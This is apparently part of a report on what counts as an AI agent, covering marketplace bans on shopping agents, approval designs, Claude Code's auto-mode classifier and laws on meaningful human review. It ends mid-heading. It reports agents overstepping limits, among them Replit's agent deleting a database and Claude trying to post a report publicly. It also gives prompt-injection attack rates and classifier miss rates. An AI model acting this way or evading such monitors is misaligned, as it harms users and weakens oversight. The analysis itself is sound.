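The OECD paper reviewed 18 sources. PPC Land reports that all 18 mention objectives and outputs (usually actions), and that autonomy is also common. Many, but not all, mention adaptiveness and influence on the environment, and only 4 mention data or input.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a newer survey of ways to test agents, uses a similar list of five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and "temporal coherence", meaning consistency of memory, context and intent over time. The dimensions come from Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025), which proposed "agenticness" as a measure of how far a system has the features people associate with agents. A thermostat would score low on most of the dimensions, without anyone having to decide whether it is an agent. Graded scores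 suit researchers comparing systems better than they suit a court, which eventually needs a yes-or-no answer.

Lassiter and Bent argue that using the word "agent" loosely causes practical problems. They cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to enter a prompt because they did not know how much the agent might do. A label that told users which actions run without approval would help them more than the word "agent" does.

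Osmond and Jego compared eleven texts in March 2026 and wrote their own definition based on the documentation of six AI developers. It includes goals, planning, multi-step action through tools, adaptation, and "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". Several of the texts they reviewed refer to a lack of *instruction*. According to their summary, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, describes agentic AI as working without step-by-step human instruction. A system can work this way and still need approval for each step. For example, a coding assistant with every approval prompt switched on receives one instruction, to fix the tests, and works out the steps itself. Its user approves each step but specifies none, so the assistant meets this criterion.

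The sources disagree most about whether agentic AI requires several agents. According to the OECD's definition and a European Commission report on the agentic AI market, it generally does. Inria (2026), the French computer science institute, also lists "orchestrated multi-agent collaboration" among the features that definitions share. Osmond and Jego call this a categorical error, and they have a good case. One model with permission to write to a live database can do serious damage, while a group of models that only message each other may affect nothing else. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of what a system can do, though it may matter for tracing responsibility.

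### The model and the loop around it

*Mind the Gap* mainly criticizes legal definitions for confusing the model with the software that lets it act. The G7 countries, for instance, directed their AI principles at "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". Osmond and Jego argue that an advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop with write access to a database. A company that puts a freely available model in such a loop and connects it to customer records transforms what the system can do without changing the model. Rules aimed at the model would miss the decisions that matter most, such as which tools the system may call and how far the developer has isolated it from other systems.

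The point about where risk comes from is sound, and the agent loop described earlier supports it, but the complaint is overstated as a description of the law. The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among the eleven texts. The others are mostly official guidance and principles, plus an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. By Osmond and Jego's own summaries, six of the eleven mention tools. They base their reading of NIST on a framework from January 2023, but by January 2026 NIST was describing agents as a model plus scaffolding, which is the distinction they want. They also judge Singapore by a 2020 framework, not the one for agents that it announced two months before their article. The older contract statutes are also free of the mistake, since E-SIGN refers to a "computer program" and what it does.

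The complaint applies better to the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk, which have the Commission assess a model's autonomy and use of tools, even though both depend heavily on the product built around the model.

Osmond and Jego also reject autonomy levels. In their view, a system becomes agentic when a developer puts the model in a loop, and this structural change is a difference in kind. This definition separates the chatbot from the coding assistant well. Levels can still be useful, however, because systems with the same loop can differ in how often they stop for a person. The scale from Feng and colleagues mostly measures that difference, although its lowest level also includes code completion, which may not need a loop.

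Their account is less clear when a person reviews every action. They define autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the execution of a call, which is very close to the human-review test. But a confirmation step does not remove the loop. The coding assistant still sends a request, waits, receives the result and chooses its next request, just as it would without confirmation prompts. The structure of its software makes it agentic, but it is not autonomous by their definition. Yet the definition they propose for lawmakers requires an agentic system to be autonomous.

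## Where do companies draw the line in their rules and products?

The online marketplace eBay uses almost the exact wording of the human-review test. Since 20 February 2026, its user agreement has barred "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" unless eBay gives permission. But that phrase comes at the end of a longer rule, and it adds very little to what the rest of the rule already bars.

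Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compares the old and new versions of eBay's rules. The old version already banned using robots, scrapers and "other automated means" to access the site for any purpose without permission. eBay kept that ban and added three examples: "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" (programs run by a large language model) and the end-to-end flows.

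Suppose the traveller also needs a second-hand suitcase, and her assistant picks one on eBay and asks her before buying it. If "without human review" describes only the flows, eBay bars the assistant as an LLM-driven bot even though she approves the purchase. If the phrase describes all three examples, none of them fits the assistant.

The first reading fits the grammar better, because the singular verb "attempts" agrees with "flow", not "agents" or "bots". It also fits a similar list that eBay added in December 2025 to its robots.txt file, where websites post instructions for automated visitors. According to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025), that list begins with "automated scraping". Scraping copies data and places no orders, so the review condition can hardly apply to it, and the items look like separate bans. However, CX Network's *eBay puts third-party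 AI agents on watchlist* paraphrases the agreement's last item as "any other tool" that places orders without review, which implies that the agents and bots do so too. US courts often read an ambiguous contract against the company that drafted it, so a user might win this point.

Winning that argument wouldn't help her much. The examples follow the words "including, without limitation", so they don't narrow the ban, and her assistant is still an automated means of using the site. Its first search breaks the agreement, before there is any order to review. An assistant needs eBay's permission to use the site, and eBay has money at stake in deciding whether to give it. CX Network reports that eBay's aims include protecting revenue as well as the experience of human buyers. eBay also sells advertising to its sellers, and an assistant comparing suitcases has little reason to look at ads.

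### Amazon's terms and the Perplexity case

Amazon makes no exception for human review. In Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), an agent is "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or on a person's instructions. The suitcase assistant is therefore an agent on Amazon with every prompt switched on. Amazon requires an agent to:

- name itself in every request it sends to the site
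- avoid imitating human typing or browsing, and leave alone the puzzles that sites use to keep computers out
- answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer
- stay away if Amazon has asked it to

The terms were still in place on 9 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* (2026). Amazon can check at least some of these things from its own side. But neither Amazon nor eBay can check human review, because it happens on the shopper's screen and the site receives the same order whether she studied it or never saw it.

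Sellers on Amazon have had similar duties since March. Amazon announced them in *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, and one seller then asked whether "automated software" included the ordinary programs that collect new orders and send back tracking numbers. Under the definition for customers, such a program would probably count as an agent, even with no AI in it.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, tested how far the law supports such rules. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under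 the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet browser from entering users' Amazon accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Appeal judges suspended the order while they considered the case, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it on 4 August.

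The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the court's understanding of the software. Comet runs on the user's own machine and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, so Perplexity probably had not broken the anti-hacking law.

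*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage in which the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also counted it among "AI agents", which is consistent because they were contrasting tools with persons, much as the drafters of UETA did in 1999. Their reasoning did not depend on whether shoppers approved each click, so an Assistant that bought things with every approval prompt turned off would still be a tool, provided that a user had directed it.

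The court limited its ruling to "access" under these two laws and to the facts before it. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and in a footnote it preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, argues that the opinion invites courts to look closely at what a provider does to help its users. A provider that does enough could count as the one accessing the site. A provider that runs its agent entirely on its own servers seems a likely candidate.

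On 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and showing shoppers a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the terms they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

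Amazon also complains that agents make shopping worse by bypassing the personalised parts of its pages, but it promotes products on those pages too. Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity has an interest too, since a shopping assistant barred from Amazon is worth much less. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that apps which buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about taking part. That position is awkward for Amazon, which has tested its own "Buy For Me" agent. Morton notes that small firms complained that the agent used their product data without consent.

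### What developers call an agent

The companies that build agents define them about as broadly as Amazon does. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as an AI model that "directs its own processes and tool use", deciding how to do a task instead of following a fixed script. The agent works in a loop until the task is done or it needs to check in with a person. Stopping to ask is therefore normal for an agent, and an assistant that asked before each of its 30 calls would still be an agent.

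OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft do not make the absence of human review a condition for calling a system an agent. OpenAI's 2025 guide for developers describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user. "Independently" could be read to exclude a system that waits for approval, but OpenAI called its own product ChatGPT *agent* while promising that it would ask before making purchases. Google Cloud's introduction to agents describes software that pursues goals and completes tasks with some autonomy. Microsoft used the term more broadly in October 2024, writing that agents range from simple question-and-answer programs to fully autonomous ones.

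A broad definition of "AI agent" appeals to marketplaces because it lets them control more software, and to developers because they can sell more products under a fashionable name.

The companies differ more in how they decide which actions need confirmation. OpenAI chose a category, actions with real-world consequences, and trained the model to recognise it. In December 2025, Google similarly said that the agent in its Chrome browser would ask the user before completing a purchase, sending a message or signing in with a saved password. Anthropic's chat apps leave more of the decision to the user, who can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, she might always let Claude read her calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. In Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, the agent mode released in 2025 asked before running any terminal command,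 though the user could tell it to stop asking.

These choices affect how often an assistant interrupts a person to ask for approval. Each company has a reason to limit interruptions, because an assistant that keeps asking is less useful and customers can switch to one that doesn't. But a company also loses customers if its assistant buys the wrong thing, so purchases tend to still require approval.

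### Payments with and without the buyer

A seller that cares about review needs some evidence that it took place. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in September 2025 with a large group of payment and technology firms, was designed to supply it. The protocol uses "mandates", records with a digital signature that make later changes detectable. In the version Google announced, what the buyer signs depends on whether she is there when the purchase happens:

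- **Human present.** The assistant finds a flight and shows her the finished order. She signs a *cart mandate*, which fixes the items, the price and the seller.
- **Human not present.** She signs an *intent mandate* in advance, with limits such as a maximum price and a time window. When a flight meets her conditions, the assistant generates the cart itself and buys it.

A third record, the payment mandate, shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present. The bank can then, for example, ask for an extra check if the buyer was absent.

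This applies the human-review test to one action. The cart mandate shows that a person approved this purchase, while the intent mandate shows only that she approved a class of purchases, so she may never have seen the ticket the assistant bought. The protocol treats both as agent purchases. It doesn't record how the assistant found the flight or whether she read the cart before signing.

The firms involved want agent purchases to become common, so they need a reliable way to settle who pays when a purchase goes wrong. A signature helps a seller or bank show that the buyer authorised the charge. It also protects the buyer, but mainly when the assistant goes beyond what she signed.

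### Five ways to approve an action

Coding agents have the widest range of approval designs, because they make many tool calls and some of those calls can do serious damage. A single product often combines several.

| Design | What the person approves | What runs without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each command | One command, before it runs | Usually only reads |
| Plan approval | A proposed sequence of steps | The steps, as the agent carries them out |
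| Allow rule | A class of future commands | Every command that matches |
| Sandbox | The limits of a closed environment | Anything that stays inside them |
| Automated review | Nothing, unless the reviewer blocks an action | Whatever the reviewer lets through |

Only a product that relies on the first design can count as a tool under the human-review test.

Plan approval moves the user's decision earlier. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent shows what it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before approving it and interrupt the work later. Anthropic says it introduced the mode because people sometimes tune out repeated prompts. It also says users tend to want a say in the overall strategy more than in each step. However, the user approves only a text plan, before the agent has generated the tool calls that follow. Some agents also hand parts of a job to "subagents", copies that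 work in parallel, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is harder for a user to follow.

An allow rule can cover far more than its author intended. A programmer who is tired of approving the same test command might allow every command that starts with "python". The agent can then write any Python program and run it without a prompt, so the rule permits nearly everything, including programs that delete files or send them to a stranger.

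A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do rather than the number of decisions. A coding agent working on a copy of a project with no internet connection can delete every file in the copy without touching the original or sending anything out. Replit applied the same principle after its agent deleted Lemkin's database. A sandbox is of limited use to the flight assistant, which has to pay an airline and write to a hotel. Many products therefore let an agent act freely inside the sandbox and require approval for any action that reaches outside it.

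Claude Code can also run without approvals, using the "--dangerously-skip-permissions" flag. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using this flag outside an isolated environment. Anthropic introduced automated review as a middle option between skipping approvals and the original default, which required approval before every file change and shell command.

### Claude Code's new default

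Anthropic first offered automated review as a preview that users had to turn on. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the process for each tool call:

1. The program applies the user's own permission rules. It sets aside allow rules broad enough to let any code run, such as the Python one.
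2. A second model, the classifier, checks the call. It looks for actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's environment.
3. If the classifier allows the call, it runs, and the user sees no prompt.
4. If the classifier blocks it, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

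The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Once, at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped it, and the program asked the user what to do. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

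Anthropic justified the new default partly with evidence that people approve nearly every prompt and miss most dangerous commands. It also has a commercial reason, since agents that don't stop for approval do more work, and Anthropic sells that work. It reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). That comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, since the people who adopt it may already be the heaviest users. Anthropic stopped charging customers on the affected plans for the classifier's computing costs, so it doesn't profit directly from the checks.

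OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly has an "Auto-review" mode and a "Full Access" mode. Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access.

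The result is weaker evidence about automated review than it seems. With all permission checks bypassed, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them and left the classifier almost nothing to catch. Auto-review made a large difference for OpenAI's model. The test also excluded the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

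On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The change therefore affects both programmers and people who use Claude for email and documents. Enterprise customers would still get a warning before their default changed.

Users can switch away from the default unless their employer has disabled auto mode for the whole organisation. In the terminal version of Claude Code, Shift+Tab switches a session from one permission mode to the next. A programmer might work in Manual mode all morning, then switch to auto mode before leaving for lunch. Under the human-review test, her tool becomes an agent when she does this, whether or not the classifier blocks anything while she is out, and it becomes a tool again when she switches back.

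## When does an approval count as human review in law?

In Manual mode, Claude Code waits for a programmer to press a key before it runs a command, but it cannot detect whether she has read the command. Judges and legislators have dealt with the same problem in automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or dismiss a driver. A company required to involve a human can have an employee approve whatever an automated process produces. Her click would probably be enough under E-SIGN, but most laws on automated decisions require more.

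### Article 22 and the token gesture

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

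There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give her view, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could have a clerk approve every automated refusal and argue that a person was involved. European data protection regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture by a person does not take a decision outside Article 22. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, also rejects token review and calls for a competent reviewer who looks at the decision properly and in good time.

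LOTI also points out that human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and organisations must carry it out to comply. The human-review test for AI agents uses only the first role.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after a private German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

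The court disagreed and held that a score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to check whether national law contained a valid exception, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

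The ruling places the decision earlier, at a point where no person was involved, so it leaves open how carefully a loan officer has to look at a score.

An agent's proposal can work like the credit score in SCHUFA. Suppose the flight assistant compares 12 flights, discards 11 and asks the traveller to approve the last one. If she accepts nearly every proposal it makes, the assistant's choice arguably has the determining role, and her approval adds little. The comparison is imperfect, since people also accept nearly everything from an adviser who is nearly always right, but the SCHUFA test depends on how much influence an output has, and a very accurate score can have as much influence as an inaccurate one.

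### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

Uber had staff who were supposed to check its systems' decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, the drivers complained that the companies used opaque algorithms in managing, fining and sacking them. One of the cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of that case, notes that they lost significant income and that there had been no personal contact with them.

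Uber argued that humans had reviewed the decisions, and the lower court agreed. The appeal court overturned that finding. It said the reviews in this case were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated.

Uber therefore had to explain the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court would not let companies use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision. The drivers' union ADCU says the required information includes the factors in each decision and their relative weights. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Amsterdam's district court later found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers.

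The Court of Justice in Luxembourg looked at how often a low score led to a refusal, while the Amsterdam court looked at what the reviewers contributed. These two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions about the same case. If a loan officer carefully investigates every application and agrees with the score 98 times out of 100, the review is more than symbolic, but the score might still have a determining role.

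### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and has since replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, sets this test:

- A decision counts as solely automated if it was taken with "no meaningful human involvement".
- Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
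- Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of case do or do not involve meaningful human involvement.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The point about profiling suggests a concern similar to the one in SCHUFA, that a person may take part in a decision that a profile has largely settled. The Act is more permissive than Article 22 about solely automated decisions. Organisations can generally make them if they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request, although tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

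For the intelligence services, the same section sets a much weaker test. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Any permission prompt with a refuse button would provide that opportunity, even if nobody read the prompt. Parliament chose a stricter test for companies, public bodies and the police.

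### California's three conditions for a reviewer

California's privacy regulations are more specific about what the reviewer has to do. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted them in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. That part covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. Technology substantially replaces a person if a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, human involvement requires the reviewer to:

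- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision"
- "review and analyze the output", along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- "have the authority to make or change the decision" based on that analysis

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, these rules do not require the business to give consumers advance notice, a way to opt out or access to an explanation. Businesses therefore have a strong reason to say that their reviewers meet the conditions.

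An earlier CPPA draft also covered output that a person used as "a key factor" in a decision. The CPPA explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it narrowed the definition to focus on a higher-risk use and make the rules simpler to implement. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that people tend to over-rely on automated systems, so a system that only assists a person can still need regulation.

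Some commenters wanted the definition to require enough time and resources for review. The CPPA replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that a reviewer who must analyse an output must already devote the necessary time and resources to it, and that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage". Others proposed that a reviewer should only have to be equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without reviewing each result. The agency also rejected this, though it said that reviewers need not examine *all* information.

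One commenter worried that the rules might cover agentic AI systems that automate routine business functions. The CPPA replied that the rules apply if a business uses such a system to make a significant decision about a consumer without human involvement, so coverage doesn't depend on whether the system is an agent.

### SB 947 and the duty to corroborate

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to MLex's *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The Act itself does not classify systems that way. It covers systems whose output is used "to assist or replace" human judgment, so adding a reviewer does not take a system outside it. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text, which sets these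 rules for decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee:

1. The employer must not rely solely on an automated system.
2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. She can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.
3. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision.
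4. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

Under the Act, once somebody shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has the burden of proving either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

Corroborating an output takes more than approving it, because the reviewer has to find support for it rather than just not object. But the Act lets her find that support in the same data the system used. If a warehouse system blames the wrong worker for a damaged pallet because somebody else was logged in under his name, a reviewer who rereads the log will confirm the mistake. An earlier version of the Act required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature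 analysis, but the final text omits that phrase.

Legislators also narrowed the bill by changing "worker" to "employee" and removing the word "deactivation", according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). It is therefore doubtful whether the bill would cover drivers like those in the Uber case if they are not employees. The Act does not define "solely" or "primarily". WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the business group CalChamber complained of "undefined standards", which seems fair for these two words. Still, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state bans sole reliance on such systems for discipline and dismissal.

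### Five elements of meaningful review

These laws and rulings use different words, but five elements recur. None of the texts lists all five.

| Element | What it means | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer understands the output and its limits | California's privacy regulations; LOTI |
| Information | She sees the output and enough else to check it | California's privacy regulations; SB 947 |
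| Time | She has long enough to analyse it | The CPPA's replies to comments |
| Authority | She can change or block the result | California's privacy regulations; partly SB 947, where a finding of error blocks the output |
| Real influence | Her review makes a difference to the decision | The SCHUFA and Uber rulings; the UK's "meaningful" involvement |

The first four can be roughly checked in advance by looking at the reviewer's training, screen, workload and powers. Real influence is harder to establish because that requires evidence of what reviewers actually do. It also matters most, since a well-trained employee with plenty of time and full authority can still approve every action without considering it.

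### The flight assistant's four approvals

The five elements work as a checklist for the traveller's four approvals, although none of these laws was written for someone approving changes to her own trip. Two of the elements, information and competence, differ a lot from one approval to the next.

| Approval | What the prompt should show | What she needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the old booking | The refund, and whether a seat on the new flight is secured | The airline's refund rules |
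| Pay for the new flight | Date, airports, total price, and the main alternatives | Fare conditions, such as baggage and changes |
| Email the hotel | The recipient and the full message | Very little |
| Update the calendar | The old and new entries | Time zones |

If the prompt shows only a request to use the assistant's payment tool, she doesn't have enough information to review the payment, however long she looks at it. The email is the easiest to review well, because the screen shows everything she needs and she knows when she will arrive. The calendar entry needs only a glance, since she can correct it later.

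Whether the traveller has enough time to review a rebooking depends partly on the airline. If it holds the seat for five minutes and she sees the prompt after four, she can't compare fares. She usually has the authority to refuse, because it is her trip and her card. An employee at a corporate travel desk may not, if her manager expects her to approve 200 rebookings a day and to explain each refusal.

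A reviewer's real influence depends on the order of the prompts. Suppose the assistant first asks to cancel the old booking, and the traveller agrees. When the payment prompt appears, she has no flight, and refusing the only option on screen may leave her stranded. She could have refused an identical payment prompt far more easily if it had come before the cancellation.

Even good approval prompts don't solve the SCHUFA problem, because the assistant has ruled out the other flights before the traveller sees anything, and that step may make most of the choice. Showing her two or three alternatives, with the reason for preferring one, would give her approval more influence than adding a second confirmation button.

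### One decision or hundreds of actions

The laws on automated decisions mostly concern a single serious decision about a person, such as a dismissal, which can justify half an hour of review. The same standard quickly becomes unworkable for an agent that may present hundreds of small actions in a day. If a coding agent makes 300 tool calls and a programmer spends two minutes analysing each, she needs ten hours, which is probably longer than doing the work herself. At five seconds each, she needs only 25 minutes, but that is hardly enough time to analyse them.

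These laws avoid the problem by covering only decisions with significant effects. That limit is hard to apply to an agent, because the step with the significant effect may not be an action that anyone would think to review. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails, and lists Article 22 among the rules that apply to them. Suppose a recruiter must approve each email before it goes out. She checks 200 rejections for the right name and a polite tone, and sends them all. If only consequential actions need review, the agent is a tool under the human-review test, because she approved every email. But the ranking decided who was rejected, and nobody reviewed it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking could itself be a solely automated decision.

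In the recruiter's case, these laws protect the rejected candidate. He was not there when the recruiter approved the email, so the law gives him rights against the employer, such as the right to an explanation or a new review by a human. The traveller reviews the action herself and loses money if she reviews it poorly. A right to contest her own approval would not help her, though she might have a claim against the assistant's provider.

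Data protection law often relies on human intervention after a decision, rather than approval beforehand, because decisions such as a bank's refusal of a loan can be reconsidered. In some cases, the UK's 2025 Act lets the police omit the usual safeguards if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Reconsideration is much less useful once an agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person.

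Adding the word "meaningful" to the test for agents also creates a practical problem. A developer can require a click before every action, but whether the clicks amount to meaningful review depends on the people who make them. Uber's reviewers satisfied one court but not the next. If two customers used identical software with identical prompts, and one read every command while the other read none, the product would be a tool for the first and an agent for the second. The approval log might show how long each prompt stayed on the screen. A two-second approval of a long command is good evidence that nobody read it, but a two-minute approval doesn't show that somebody did, because the programmer may have been away from the screen.

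## How well do people review the actions of AI agents?

People review agents' actions poorly when approval requests are frequent and mostly harmless, as they usually are with coding agents. In an experiment with more than 1,000 paid testers, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. People do better with a short series of requests in plain language, but they still approve many actions that the task did not call for.

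### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The experiment was part of the case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being tested. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

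Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share of commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and so the two figures come from different people. People who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

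Programmers at work might do better or worse than the testers. The testers were not working on their own code and faced no consequences for mistakes, which probably made them less careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have helped. Anthropic also ran the comparison, and it benefits when its agents stop for fewer approvals.

A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, since software that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. The August results don't include a false alarm rate. They show that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were right. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff.

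According to the same post, however, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

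Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an independent test of approval systems, found that auto mode blocked few of the dangerous commands in one set of tasks.

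### What a 13.6% catch rate means over a working week

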